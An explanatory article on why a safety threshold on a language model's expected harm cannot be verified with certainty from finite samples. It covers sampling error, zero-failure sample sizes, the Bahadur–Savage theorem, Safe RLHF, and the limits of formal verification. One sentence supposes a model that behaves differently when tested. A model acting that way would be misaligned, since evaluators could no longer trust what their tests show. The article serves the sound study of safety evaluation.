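# Estimating Expected Harm from Finite Samples: Why a Safety Threshold Cannot Be Verified with Certainty

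## The constraint and what has to be estimated

A safety constraint on an AI system limits the harm its outputs may do. For language models, which take in a text (the prompt) and return another (the response), researchers often limit the mean harm per response. This mean, taken over everything users will ask and everything the model may answer, must not exceed a fixed number. Nobody can list all those prompts and responses, so the mean cannot be calculated. Evaluators estimate it from a sample, typically hundreds or thousands of responses, and the estimate will usually differ from the true mean by an unknown amount. Most of the difficulty in verifying a safety threshold comes from having to infer the true mean from a sample.

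### The constraint in words and symbols

Let x stand for a prompt and y for a response. The cost C(x, y) is a number that measures how harmful y is as an answer to x. Prompts come from a distribution D, which assigns to each possible prompt the frequency with which users send it. The model, written π, adds a second source of chance, because it normally picks its words partly at random and can answer the same prompt differently on each run. The expected harm μ is the average cost over both:

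μ = E[C(x, y)], with x ~ D and y ~ π(· | x)

Here E means an average weighted by probability, and ~ means that the quantity on its left is a random draw from the distribution on its right. The constraint is μ ≤ τ, where the threshold τ is the largest expected harm that the developer or regulator accepts.

Suppose users send only two prompts, one 90% of the time and the other 10%. The model always answers the common prompt harmlessly, at cost 0. When it answers the rare prompt, 5% of its answers are harmful, at cost 1, and the rest are harmless. Then μ = 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005. This model meets a threshold of 0.01 but violates a threshold of 0.002.

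Many evaluations, including this example, label each response only as safe or unsafe. If unsafe responses score 1 and safe ones score 0, μ is the unsafe rate p, the probability that a random prompt produces an unsafe response, and the constraint becomes p ≤ τ. A judge assigns the labels. In *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models*, Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues (2026) allow the judge to be a list of banned words, a trained classifier or a human moderator. They define the probability of a harmful output for one fixed prompt, and averaging that probability over D gives p. Even with τ as low as 0.2%, an assistant that answers a million prompts a day can satisfy the constraint while giving 2,000 unsafe responses a day.

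### Why nobody observes the average

Written as a sum, the expected harm is

μ = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π(y | x) C(x, y)

The inner sum runs over every response the model could give to one prompt. A response is a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary, so a vocabulary of V tokens allows V^L sequences of length L. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports a vocabulary of 201,088 tokens for both models. For responses of 128 tokens, the maximum length in the experiments of Nazeri and colleagues and no more than a paragraph or so of English, that makes about 7 × 10^678 sequences. The number would still be too large to enumerate with a different vocabulary. The tokenizers in *The African Language Tax* (2026), a comparison of how current models split text, have vocabularies of about 100,000 to 250,000 tokens, which give between roughly 10^640 and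 10^691 sequences.

Any single term of the inner sum is easy to compute. The model assigns a probability to each next token, and the product of those probabilities along a response is the probability of the whole response. But there are too many terms to compute them all, and no usable formula gives a response's harm label, so the judge has to evaluate each response to label it. Nazeri and colleagues conclude that nobody can compute the harm probability exactly in general, even for one prompt, and they look for provable bounds instead.

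The outer sum poses a different problem because its weights, D(x), are unknown. A developer's logs of past conversations or collected test prompts are at best examples from D. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, describes test questions as a draw from an "unobservable population of questions". NIST's *New Report*, a February 2026 notice from the US standards agency, similarly distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on a fixed set of test questions, from generalized accuracy, which is performance across the wider universe of similar questions. The two can differ, and they need different calculations of uncertainty. A constraint on a deployed assistant is a claim about the wider universe of prompts, since users do not keep to a published list. For a fixed list, Wang's analysis would leave only the model's own randomness to measure.

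### Estimating from a sample

Sampling terms are easiest to follow using an example model with an unsafe rate of 10%, which is far too high for most purposes but makes counting easy.

A *sample* is the set of cases that the evaluator observes. Suppose she draws ten prompts, collects one response to each, and the judge labels two responses unsafe. An *estimator* is a rule for turning a sample into a guess at the unknown quantity. The most common one is the *sample mean*, the sum of the costs divided by their number n, which here is 2/10, or 20%. This guess is double the true rate of 10%. Another ten prompts might well give 0% or 10%.

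*Bias* is the difference between an estimator's average value over all possible samples and the true value. The sample mean is unbiased, so over many samples of ten it averages 10%, the true rate. A developer can easily introduce bias without altering any data. If they run the ten-prompt test twice and publish only the lower result, the published figure averages about 5% for this same model, a bias of minus five percentage points.

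An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one sample, and how far depends on the *variance* of the costs, the average squared distance of a single cost from the mean. For costs of 0 or 1 the variance is p(1 − p), here 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. The *standard error*, the typical distance between the sample mean and the true mean, is √(variance/n). With ten responses it is √(0.09/10), or about 9.5 percentage points, nearly as large as the 10% rate itself. With 1,000 responses, a hundred times as many, it is only ten times smaller, about 0.95 points.

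The evaluator does not know p, so in practice she puts the variance of her own sample into the formula. Two unsafe responses out of ten give 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and an estimated standard error of about 12.6 points. (That is the version Wang uses. Many statisticians divide by n − 1 instead of n when they compute the variance, which gives 0.178 here and removes a small downward bias.)

All of this assumes that the draws are *independent and identically distributed* (i.i.d.), meaning that no draw depends on another and all come from the same distribution. Ten prompts picked separately at random from the same day's traffic come close. Suppose instead that the evaluator collects 2,000 responses by running 20 prompts 100 times each. If the model always fails on some prompts and never on the rest, the repeats add no information, and she effectively has 20 observations. Her true standard error is then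 about 6.7 points, while the simple formula with n = 2,000 gives 0.67.

Wang makes the general point by splitting the total variance into data variance, which comes from the choice of prompts, and prediction variance, which comes from the randomness of the model's answers to a given prompt. Sampling more responses per prompt reduces only the prediction variance. The mistake can be large on real evaluations too. *evalci* (2026), which presents a software library for putting error bars on test results, cites earlier work in which standard errors that account for repeated sampling of the same item were more than three times the usual ones.

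### Two samples, two verdicts

Suppose the threshold is 0.2% and a model's true unsafe rate is 0.3%, so it violates the constraint. One evaluator samples 2,000 responses and finds 3 unsafe, an estimate of 0.15%, so the model appears to comply. A second evaluator repeats the test with fresh prompts and finds 8 unsafe, an estimate of 0.4%. Neither evaluator made a mistake, since the standard error is about 0.12 percentage points and both results are ordinary for this model. About 28% of such tests would find four or fewer unsafe responses, giving an estimate at or below the threshold.

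Published capability scores vary in the same way. According to *evalci*, when a model samples its answers at random, its scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two different models. This variation is a nuisance for a leaderboard, but it is more serious for a safety threshold, because the verdict can depend on which prompts were sampled.

### How the constraint enters training

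Developers use constraints of this kind to train models as well as to test them. Safe RLHF is an early and influential example. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of responses, a second model learns to predict their preferences as a numerical reward, and the language model is trained to produce responses that score highly on that reward. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which often conflict. For example, a refusal can be safe but useless.

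Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) separated helpfulness from harmlessness in *Safe RLHF*. Their annotators ranked responses once for each, and also labelled a response safe if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm, and unsafe otherwise. They trained a reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a cost model on the harmlessness rankings and safety labels. The cost model's output is positive for responses it classes as harmful and negative for those it classes as harmless.

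The goal they first wrote down was strict: maximise the reward while the cost stays at or below zero for every prompt and every response. Because reinforcement learning offers no straightforward way to enforce that across all possible responses, they relaxed it to a constraint on the average:

maximise E[R(x, y)] subject to E[C(x, y)] ≤ 0

Zero on this scale marks the border between harmless and harmful, so the constraint does not require zero harm. *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization* (Peng, Guo and colleagues, 2024) gives an example with two prompts, whose responses have costs of −10 and 5. The average is −2.5, so the constraint holds even though the second response is harmful. Dai and colleagues included an adjustable margin for tightening the limit, and they lowered the threshold to −3 after a first round at zero.

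Training then maximises the model's reward minus λ times its cost, where the penalty weight λ changes as training goes on. When the average cost is above the threshold, λ rises and harmful responses lower the model's score more; when it is below, λ falls and helpfulness counts for more. The true average is unavailable, so the algorithm uses a moving average of the cost model's recent outputs. After three rounds of training on Alpaca-7B, a small open model of the time, the share of responses to the evaluation prompts that annotators labelled harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%.

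That is a large improvement, but it doesn't tell us how likely the finished model is to satisfy the constraint. The algorithm compares an estimate with the threshold as though the estimate were the true value. The model also changes with every update, so the moving average mixes costs from successive versions of it. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, pointed out the missing guarantee and tried Safe RLHF at five thresholds, checking each resulting model on a large held-out dataset. The models met the constraint at 0, −4 and −7 and violated it at −9 and −12. With one training run per threshold, as they acknowledge, the results are little evidence of how often the method fails, but they do show that a model trained to meet a threshold can still violate it.

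Later work keeps the constraint. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) and *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) both restate it with a general threshold in place of zero. Some of the later work changes the estimate, though, replacing the sample mean with a confidence bound, which adds an allowance for sampling error.

### Two thousand prompts and no failures

For example, a developer might set τ = 0.2% for an assistant. An evaluator draws 2,000 prompts independently from the same distribution as users' prompts and records one response to each. A judge, assumed for now to make no errors, labels every response, and none is harmful.

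The sample mean is 0%, while a model exactly at the threshold would produce four harmful responses in such a test on average. The standard error can't be used to judge how far to trust this apparent pass. When all the costs in a sample are equal, the sample variance is zero, so the estimated standard error is also zero, as if the test had measured p perfectly. *Scoring What Matters* (2026), a study of methods for comparing language models, found in an early round of experiments that 30–49% of the prompt-level cells in some configurations had zero variance, simply because all the sampled pairs agreed. It warns that zero observed variance "does not imply zero population variance".

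A count of zero does not mean that harmful responses are impossible. Nazeri and colleagues asked a small Llama model for the ingredients of an explosive and used a short list of chemical names to judge whether its responses were harmful. Ordinary sampling with a budget of 1,000 generated tokens found no harmful responses at any setting they tried. A directed search with the same budget did find some, proving that their total probability was above zero at every setting, though it was always less than one in a million.

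The evaluator has 2,000 harmless responses, an estimate of zero, and an error bar of zero, which she cannot trust. What can she conclude about whether p is at most 0.2%?

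## Why no finite sample can settle the question with certainty

She cannot be certain that p is at most 0.2%, because a model with a higher unsafe rate can also give 2,000 harmless responses in a row. A larger sample makes that less likely but never impossible. She can instead limit how often her procedure passes a model that violates the threshold. For τ = 0.2% and an error probability of 5%, this takes at least 1,497 prompts, assuming the harm from each response is scored as 0 or 1. If the harm from a single response has no known maximum, no sample size gives her a useful upper bound on the mean without a further assumption.

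### The all-safe sample

If a model's unsafe rate is p, each response is safe with probability 1 − p. With independent draws these probabilities multiply, so the probability that n responses are all safe is

(1 − p)^n

If a model fails each prompt independently with probability p, it answers n prompts without a failure with probability (1 − p)^n, which is positive for every p below 1. A model with p = 0.3% violates the threshold, yet it has about a 0.25% chance (0.997^2000) of answering 2,000 prompts without a failure. If 400 developers each submitted such a model, we would expect about one of the models to have no failures. At p = 1%, the chance is about two in a billion, which is negligible in practice but not zero.

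Any rule that uses the labels, including one cleverer than "certify if nothing fails", amounts to a list of the samples on which the evaluator certifies the model. A particular sequence of n labels, k of them unsafe, has probability p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), which is positive for every p strictly between 0 and 1. So if the list contains even one sample, she will sometimes certify a model with p = 0.3%. The only rule that never certifies a violating model is the one with an empty list, which certifies no models, including compliant ones.

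Reading the responses instead of just counting labels does not give her certainty. Another model could answer all 2,000 prompts identically and respond harmfully to some other group of prompts that makes up 0.3% of traffic. A full record of her prompts and the answers would be the same for both models. Sampling until the result looks stable does not give her certainty either. The sample mean converges on p as the sample grows, but whenever she stops, the same argument applies to the sample she has.

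Small samples can miss harmful behavior. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) tested several models on 313 harmful requests. When each model gave one answer per request, always choosing the most likely next token, only a small portion of the requests produced a harmful answer. As more answers were sampled at random, up to 10,000 per request, the number of requests with at least one harmful answer rose steadily for every model. Some failures appeared only after thousands of tries, and counting them could change which model ranked as safer.

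A random sample is often logically compatible with every possible distribution, so *The Topology of Statistical Verifiability* (Genin and Kelly, 2017) replaces infallible verification with a weaker standard called verifiability in chance. A hypothesis meets this standard if, for every error probability above zero, some method keeps its chance of error within that limit and, when the hypothesis is true, becomes increasingly likely to confirm it as the sample grows. The inquirer has to choose the error probability before the method, because a single method that satisfied every error probability at once would have no chance of error.

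By their main theorem, this works only for a hypothesis that remains true when the distribution changes very slightly. "The unsafe rate is below 0.2%" qualifies, because a model at 0.19% still complies after a small enough change. "The unsafe rate is zero" does not qualify, because even a tiny change can raise the rate to, say, one in a billion. Statistical testing therefore cannot verify a threshold of zero even at an error probability of 5%, since any test that passes violating models at most 5% of the time will also pass a perfect model at most 5% of the time. A model exactly at a positive threshold has the same problem, so evaluators can only expect to certify models that are some way below it.

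### Refuting a threshold

Failures are more informative than successes when τ = 0. If the judge labelled it correctly, a single harmful response proves that p is above zero and therefore exceeds the threshold. Nazeri and colleagues showed this for a small Llama model using a directed search.

For any positive threshold, though, refutation is also only probable. A compliant model with p = 0.1% will produce eight or more failures in 2,000 prompts, an observed rate of at least 0.4%, about 0.1% of the time. Even 2,000 failures out of 2,000 would be possible for a model exactly at the 0.2% threshold, with probability 0.002^2000, or about 10^−5398. Rejecting a model after that result would be sensible, but it would not be certain that the model exceeded the threshold.

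### When certainty is possible

An evaluator can be certain that an assistant meets a safety threshold if the population of prompts is finite and she can check nearly all of it. Suppose an assistant will only ever receive prompts from a list of 10,000, all equally common, and always gives the same answer to the same prompt. A threshold of 0.2% allows 20 failures. If the evaluator checks 9,980 prompts and finds no failures, the assistant meets the threshold even if it fails on all of the remaining 20. If she checks only 9,979, she can't be certain, because the assistant could fail on all of the remaining 21 and exceed the threshold. Few deployed assistants receive prompts from a fixed list and answer them this consistently.

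A threshold at or above the largest possible harm is also certain to hold, but only because every model meets it. If a judge scores harm from 0 to 5, for example, expected harm cannot exceed 5. Finally, the argument does not apply to an evaluator who reasons from the model's weights instead of sampling its outputs, though mathematical proofs about large models also have limits.

### The minimum sample size

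Since she cannot reduce the error probability to zero, the evaluator chooses a small value δ and designs the test to stay within it. The strictest sensible rule is to certify only if n prompts produce no failures at all. The violating model most likely to slip through is one barely above the threshold, and it passes with probability just under (1 − τ)^n. To keep this at or below δ she needs

(1 − τ)^n ≤ δ

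Taking logarithms and dividing by ln(1 − τ), which is negative and so reverses the inequality, gives

n ≥ ln(1/δ) / −ln(1 − τ)

For τ = 0.2% and δ = 5%, this is 2.9957 / 0.002002, or 1,496.4, so she needs 1,497 prompts. When τ is small, −ln(1 − τ) is almost equal to τ, and ln(1/0.05) is almost 3, so n ≈ 3/τ.

With too few prompts, even a result with no harmful responses is too weak to certify a model at δ = 5%, because a model just above the threshold would produce it more than 5% of the time. The evaluator with 2,000 harmless responses can certify at δ = 5%, because a model just above the threshold would pass her test only about 1.8% of the time. Certifying at δ = 1% would take 2,301 prompts.

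| Threshold τ | Prompts without a failure, δ = 5% | Prompts without a failure, δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.2% | 1,497 | 2,301 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |

Reducing the error probability from 5% to 1% requires only about 50% more prompts, but each tenfold reduction in the threshold τ requires ten times as many. For very low rates, evaluators look for methods other than plain sampling.

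Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied this arithmetic to eight widely used test suites for language models. Seven of them have the 299 prompts needed at a rate of 1%. None has the 2,995 needed at 0.1%, since the largest contains 2,100. A model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would go through StrongREJECT's 313 prompts without a failure 73.1% of the time, and through AdvBench's 520 prompts 59.4% of the time. A clean result on AdvBench still supports a claim, namely that the rate is at most 0.57% with 95% confidence. Kaur recommends that laboratories publish bounds like this one instead of reporting only that they saw no harmful outputs. (These figures treat the prompts in each suite as independent, which is generous, because many suites contain families of near-duplicates.)

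Medicine has used the same calculation, called the "rule of three", for decades. If none of n patients has a particular adverse reaction, the 95% upper limit on its rate is about 3/n. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends the rule because "zero events detected" does not show that a treatment is free of a suspected effect. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance tells drug companies to use it for reactions that appear only after a drug goes on sale. This can put a reaction in a higher frequency category than its true rate warrants, because an upper limit also covers rates well above the likely one.

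The minimum sample protects against passing bad models, but it also fails many good ones. A model with p = 0.1%, half the threshold, has only a 22% chance of producing no failures in 1,497 prompts. To pass 95% of the time, a model would need an unsafe rate of about 0.0034%, roughly one-sixtieth of the threshold. The evaluator can allow one failure, but she would then need about 2,370 prompts for the same protection against bad models.

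### Harm with no known maximum

So far we have scored the harm of each response as 0 or 1. This makes the statistics manageable, but it counts an insulting reply and ruinous financial advice as equally harmful. Suppose a developer instead measures harm in dollars of damage and wants the mean to stay below $1 per response.

A model might cause no damage except in one response in a million, when it causes a loss of $10 million. Its mean loss per response would be 0.000001 × $10,000,000 = $10, ten times the $1 threshold. A sample of 2,000 responses would miss the event 99.8% of the time, and a sample of 100,000 would miss it about 90% of the time. Whenever a sample misses the event, every loss the evaluator observes is zero. A sample of three million would miss it only 5% of the time, but would almost certainly miss a loss of $10 billion that occurs once in a billion responses, which would also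 add $10 to the mean. A large enough sample will probably catch any particular event, but a rarer event that it would probably miss could still put the mean above the threshold.

The problem can arise even without a single freak event. Some quantities are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that extreme values are rare but still contribute significantly to the average. Suppose the cost of a response is always at least $1 and exceeds c dollars with probability 1/c^1.1. Half of all responses then cost less than $1.88, but the mean is $11, and half of that mean comes from the most costly 1 in 2,000 responses. An evaluator who samples 2,000 responses will see about one of these, and often none. If the exponent were 1 instead of 1.1, the mean would be infinite, but the average of any sample would still be finite.

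### The Bahadur–Savage theorem

Two statisticians, Bahadur and Savage, proved that no method of analysis can overcome this, in *The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems* (1956). Their theorem concerns a family of distributions, which here are all the cost distributions that the evaluator considers possible. It has three conditions:

- Every distribution in the family has a finite mean.
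- For every real number, some distribution in the family has that number as its mean.
- Any mixture of two distributions in the family is also in the family. A mixture draws from one distribution with some fixed probability and from the other the rest of the time.

Under these conditions, any test of the mean that rejects a true hypothesis at most 5% of the time will also reject a false one at most 5% of the time. Harm that cannot be negative does not meet the condition on means, because its mean cannot be negative either. The part of the argument that matters for an upper limit still works, because it requires only that harm can be arbitrarily large. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a short proof, adapted here to a safety threshold.

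Suppose the evaluator uses n harm values to decide whether to certify a model, and her rule certifies a violating model with probability at most δ, whatever the model's harm distribution. Let P be a compliant model's harm distribution, with mean m below τ, and let q be the probability that she certifies that model.

1. Choose a mean y above τ, and a tiny probability ε.
2. Construct a new distribution P′. With probability 1 − ε it draws a cost from P, and with probability ε it gives one huge loss L = (y − (1 − ε)m)/ε. The mean of P′ is then exactly y, so a model with these costs violates the threshold.
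3. A sample of n costs from P′ contains no huge loss with probability (1 − ε)^n. When that happens, it is simply a sample from P. So the rule certifies P′ with probability at least (1 − ε)^n × q.
4. Because P′ violates the threshold, that probability is at most δ. Therefore q ≤ δ/(1 − ε)^n.
5. This holds for every ε, since L can grow as ε shrinks. As ε approaches zero, (1 − ε)^n approaches 1, which leaves q ≤ δ.

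So at δ = 5%, even an excellent model passes at most 5% of the time, no matter how large the sample is. The evaluator could do equally well by ignoring the data and certifying 5% of models at random.

Confidence bounds fail for the same reason. A procedure whose upper bound is at least as large as the true mean 95% of the time, for every possible distribution, must return infinity at least 95% of the time. The range from zero to infinity is a valid confidence set, "but not a useful one", as *Empirical Bernstein and betting confidence intervals for randomized quasi-Monte Carlo* (2025) puts it. Chen (2023), in *Notes on The Nonexistence of Certain Statistical Procedures in Nonparametric Problems*, sets out the original version of this result, which also covers evaluators who decide as they go when to stop sampling.

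Many evaluators would nevertheless compute a sample mean and add about two standard errors. They usually justify this by the central limit theorem, under which the sample mean is approximately normal when n is large. But how large n must be depends on the cost distribution, which the evaluator does not know, and no single n is large enough for every distribution. If all 100,000 sampled costs are zero, the standard error is zero and the interval excludes the true mean of $10. *Sound Statistical Model Checking for Probabilities and Expected Rewards (extended version)*, by Budde, Hartmanns and colleagues (2024), found this shortcut in many of the software tools engineers use to estimate system reliability by simulation. The intervals from those tools miss the true value more often than the stated confidence level allows.

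If costs cannot be negative, a sample can still give a lower bound on the mean, because unseen events can only raise it. Suppose 100 of 2,000 responses each cost $50 or more. With 95% confidence, at least 4.2% of all responses cost that much, so the mean is at least 0.042 × $50 = $2.10, and the model violates a threshold of $1. *Finite-sample nonparametric mean tests* (Zhu and Duchi, 2026) develops more powerful tests of this kind, which need no assumption about the largest value or the variance. Unfortunately for safety, an evaluator can show that the expected harm is too high but cannot, without further assumptions, show that it is low enough.

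### Assumptions that restore an upper bound

*The Role of Assumptions in Statistical Decisions* (Hoeffding, 1956) describes a tradeoff: a broad assumption is more likely to be true, but a narrow one allows better decisions if it holds. As assumptions get weaker, the worst-case performance of the best decision rule generally declines, and eventually it may be no better than that of a rule that ignores the observations. Assumptions are already this weak when the evaluator estimates the mean of a harm with no upper limit, so the evaluator has to add a stronger one.

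The table shows what she could conclude, with 95% confidence, from 100,000 responses, none of which caused harm. Each row uses a different assumption or changes what she is trying to measure.

| Assumption or change | Conclusion | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| None | No upper limit on the mean | Nothing |
| No response costs over $10 million | Mean at most about $300 | Any larger loss |
| Standard deviation of costs at most $100 | Mean at most about $0.55 | Rare losses large enough to raise the standard deviation above $100 |
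| Count any loss above $10,000 as $10,000 | Capped mean at most about $0.30 | The excess over $10,000 |
| Every kind of harm occurs in at least 0.01% of responses | No harm at all | All rarer kinds of harm |
| Limit a quantile instead of the mean | At least 99.997% of responses cost nothing | The size of the other losses |

The $300 follows from the rule of three. If 100,000 sampled responses cost nothing, the rule limits the share of responses that cost anything to about 0.003%. If each of those costs the maximum B, the mean is at most 3B/n, where n is the number of responses sampled. This bound grows in proportion to B, and there is no bound if costs have no maximum. Lowering it to $10 would require about three million responses, all harmless. If the sample includes some losses, the evaluator needs a different formula for bounded costs.

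An evaluator can sometimes derive a maximum instead of assuming one, as Budde and colleagues do for simulated systems. If a run lasts a fixed number of steps and no step adds more than a known amount, the number of steps times that amount gives a limit for the whole run. For runs that can go on indefinitely, they prove that a suitable limit still exists for any finite system of the kind they study, but it is too large to be practical. A developer might similarly limit what an AI agent can lose from an account by putting only $500 in it, though this would not limit the damage the agent could do in other ways.

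A bound on the spread of the costs is less restrictive than a maximum, because it allows large losses if they are rare enough. If at most a fraction p of responses cost anything, and the standard deviation is at most σ, the mean is at most σ√(p/(1 − p)). With σ = $100, this gives the $0.55 in the table. But the model with the one-in-a-million loss of $10 million has a standard deviation of $10,000, so an evaluator who assumes $100 excludes that model before looking at any data. If she allows $10,000, the bound rises to about $55.

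She has to name a figure for the standard deviation, because assuming that it is finite is not enough. She cannot get this figure from the sample. Chen explains that Bahadur and Savage's argument applies to the variance as well as the mean, so the data give no useful upper bound on the variance.

Recent methods make efficient use of a bound that comes from outside the data. *Gaussian-efficient nonasymptotic confidence sets for unbounded means* (Ramdas and Martinez-Taboada, 2026) starts from a known limit on a moment higher than the variance, such as the average fourth power of the distance from the mean. Its intervals are valid at every sample size and, as the sample grows, become as narrow as those from the usual normal approximation. The paper also covers harms whose extremes are no more common than those of a normal distribution with a known standard deviation s. In experiments with 1,000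 observations, when the true standard deviation was a quarter of s, its intervals were about 0.63 times as wide as the standard ones. Guessing s too high therefore wastes less data than it used to, but guessing it too low still invalidates the result.

Certainty is out of reach even when the observed losses look well behaved. Hoeffding considered distributions that are normal except that a tiny fraction of the observations may come from any other distribution. However small that fraction is, no test with a finite expected number of observations does better than guessing at telling a mean of zero from a mean that is some fixed positive multiple of the standard deviation. A histogram that fits a normal curve almost perfectly is therefore no evidence against a rare loss large enough to dominate the mean.

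Capping the loss avoids any claim about the extremes because it replaces the true mean with a capped mean. With a cap of $10,000, the one-in-a-million event adds one cent to the capped mean, compared with $10 to the true mean. A certificate for the capped mean therefore does not cover catastrophic losses, but capping may be reasonable if a developer deals with those losses separately, for instance by denying the model access to systems where they could happen.

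*You can't estimate the mean*, a blog post on the theorem, suggests assuming that there are no rare events instead of no large ones, as in the row that sets a minimum frequency of 0.01%. If every kind of harm were at least that common, 100,000 responses would almost certainly reveal any given kind. The post adds that rare things are often quite common in practice. It is hard to see what would justify such a minimum for a model that answers millions of different questions.

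The post also suggests estimating the median, the value that half of all costs fall below. For safety, a higher quantile is more useful, such as the cost that 99.9% of responses stay below. This needs no assumption about the size of losses, because the evaluator only has to test an unsafe rate. The evaluator picks a cost c, labels a response unsafe if it costs more than c, and tests whether fewer than 0.1% of responses are unsafe. The test doesn't measure how far costs exceed c, so two models can both pass even if the worst 0.1% of responses cost $1,000 each from one and $10 million each from the other.

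## Whether a mathematical proof can replace sampling

A language model's weights fix the probability of every response to every prompt. A developer who has the weights might therefore hope to prove that the unsafe rate is at most 0.2% without drawing any sample. Such a proof would have no error probability, and it would hold even for a model that behaves differently when tested. Engineers do prove things of this kind about very small networks. For a language model there are three obstacles:

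- Undecidability: no procedure gives the right answer for every possible program.
- Intractability: a procedure exists but would take too long.
- Specification: the proof covers only a formal definition of harm and the inputs it assumes.

Intractability and specification matter more than undecidability for a model with limited prompt and response lengths, although much of the recent theory concerns undecidability.

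### Rice's theorem

Suppose a checker could read any program's code and always report correctly whether the program will ever print harmful text. A programmer could then write a program that runs the checker on its own code, prints harmful text if the verdict is "safe", and prints nothing if the verdict is "unsafe". Either verdict would be wrong, so no such checker exists. Alan Turing used a similar argument in the 1930s to prove that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually stop.

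Rice's theorem (1953) extends the undecidability of the halting problem to every property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) explains that "never produces harmful output" is such a property.

The theorem rules out a checker that works for all programs, but many individual programs are easy to verify, such as one that prints "hello" and stops. Others are short, yet nobody has been able to verify them. *No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) describes a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and takes a forbidden action if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe if and only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which nobody has proved. Running it for a million steps would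 not help settle whether it is safe, since mathematicians know of no counterexample below 4 × 10^18.

### What the 2026 papers prove

A verifier is *sound* if it certifies no system that violates the property, *complete* if it certifies every system that satisfies it, and *tractable* if its running time grows only polynomially with the size of the system. Agarwal (2026), in *No Certificate for Alignment*, argues that no verifier can be all three when the property has to hold over an open-ended range of inputs, though a verifier can be any two. Exhaustive solvers are sound and complete but not tractable. Methods that check only a limited region are sound and tractable but leave everything outside that region uncertified. A verifier that passes every system is complete and tractable, but its approval is no evidence that a system satisfies the property. A statistical test with δ = 5% is only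 tractable, because it can pass a system that violates the property and fail one that satisfies it.

In one of the two parts of the argument, Agarwal applies Rice's theorem to systems that can carry out any computation, and adds an older result that verifying a feedforward network, in which numbers pass once from input to output, is *NP-hard*. This means that no known method is fast in every case, and none exists unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

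The other part concerns a verifier that can only query the system on finitely many inputs, so it repeats the sampling argument and places no limit on proofs. In Agarwal's example, a classifier outputs 1 for every input above a number θ and counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. Classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 agree on every input outside the gap between those numbers, so queries outside the gap cannot distinguish them. But a verifier who can read θ, the classifier's only parameter, does not need any queries.

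Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, considers systems that rewrite themselves. If an update rule turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one, under some further conditions no algorithm can tell, for every program, whether the next update will change its safety status. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status after the update, rather than to the property of being safe. It assumes that programs have unlimited memory and that an update's effect depends only on what the program does, not on how its code does it. Further training of a neural network need not meet the second assumption, since two networks with identical behaviour but different weights can change differently under the same training.

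If programs may run for only T steps, the problem is no longer undecidable, because a checker can always find the answer by running the program for T steps. Pérez-Acle proves that any checker that is always right must take roughly that long on some program, because a program can again run the checker on itself and do the opposite of what it predicts. A faster checker must sometimes abstain or make a mistake. This result describes the worst case. In simulations on 2.2 million random programs, Pérez-Acle found the obstruction to be "adversarial rather than typical".

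Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, are harder to verify if their inputs can be any length. *Transformers are Inherently Succinct* (Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin, 2025) proves that even checking whether a simplified transformer accepts any input at all is EXPSPACE-complete, so in the worst case the memory needed grows exponentially with the transformer's size. For some of these transformers, the length of the shortest accepted input grows doubly exponentially with size and soon exceeds that of any real prompt.

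### Which results apply to a deployed model

A deployed model has a maximum prompt length, a maximum response length and a fixed number of bits for each weight. It therefore has finitely many possible prompts and responses, and a computer could in principle find the unsafe rate by checking them all. Agarwal accepts that Rice's theorem does not cover such models and relies on NP-hardness for them.

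| Result | What it covers | Does it apply to one deployed model? |
|---|---|---|
| Rice's theorem | Programs with unlimited time and memory | No |
| Undecidability under self-modification | Programs that rewrite themselves, with unlimited memory | No, while the weights stay fixed |
| Cost of an always-correct checker under a time limit | Programs that can run the checker on themselves | Only if the model can write and run code |
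| EXPSPACE-completeness | Transformers with inputs of any length | Not directly |
| NP-hardness | Feedforward networks of any size | As a warning about the worst case |

NP-hardness describes how the worst-case running time grows across a whole family of networks, so one particular network in that family might still be easy to verify. Nobody has shown that language models are easy to verify, though, and checking every possible response is infeasible because a single prompt has about 10^678 possible responses of 128 tokens.

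### The halting-machines reply

Melo and colleagues point out that Rice's theorem concerns arbitrary programs, which developers do not have to build. If developers build systems only from parts that always finish within a limited number of steps, alignment becomes decidable. An ordinary neural network meets this condition because it performs a fixed amount of computation on each input. If inputs have L bits, a verifier can check all 2^L of them. An agent that calls a model in a loop might never stop, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter that eventually forces it to.

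This answers the objection from Rice's theorem, but Melo and colleagues call the exhaustive check "decidable, though intractable". They suggest 2^80 checks as an example of a tractable limit. A computer that checked 10^18 inputs per second would need two weeks to do that many. With the 201,088-token vocabulary of OpenAI's open models, 2^80 checks would cover every prompt of four tokens but not every prompt of five.

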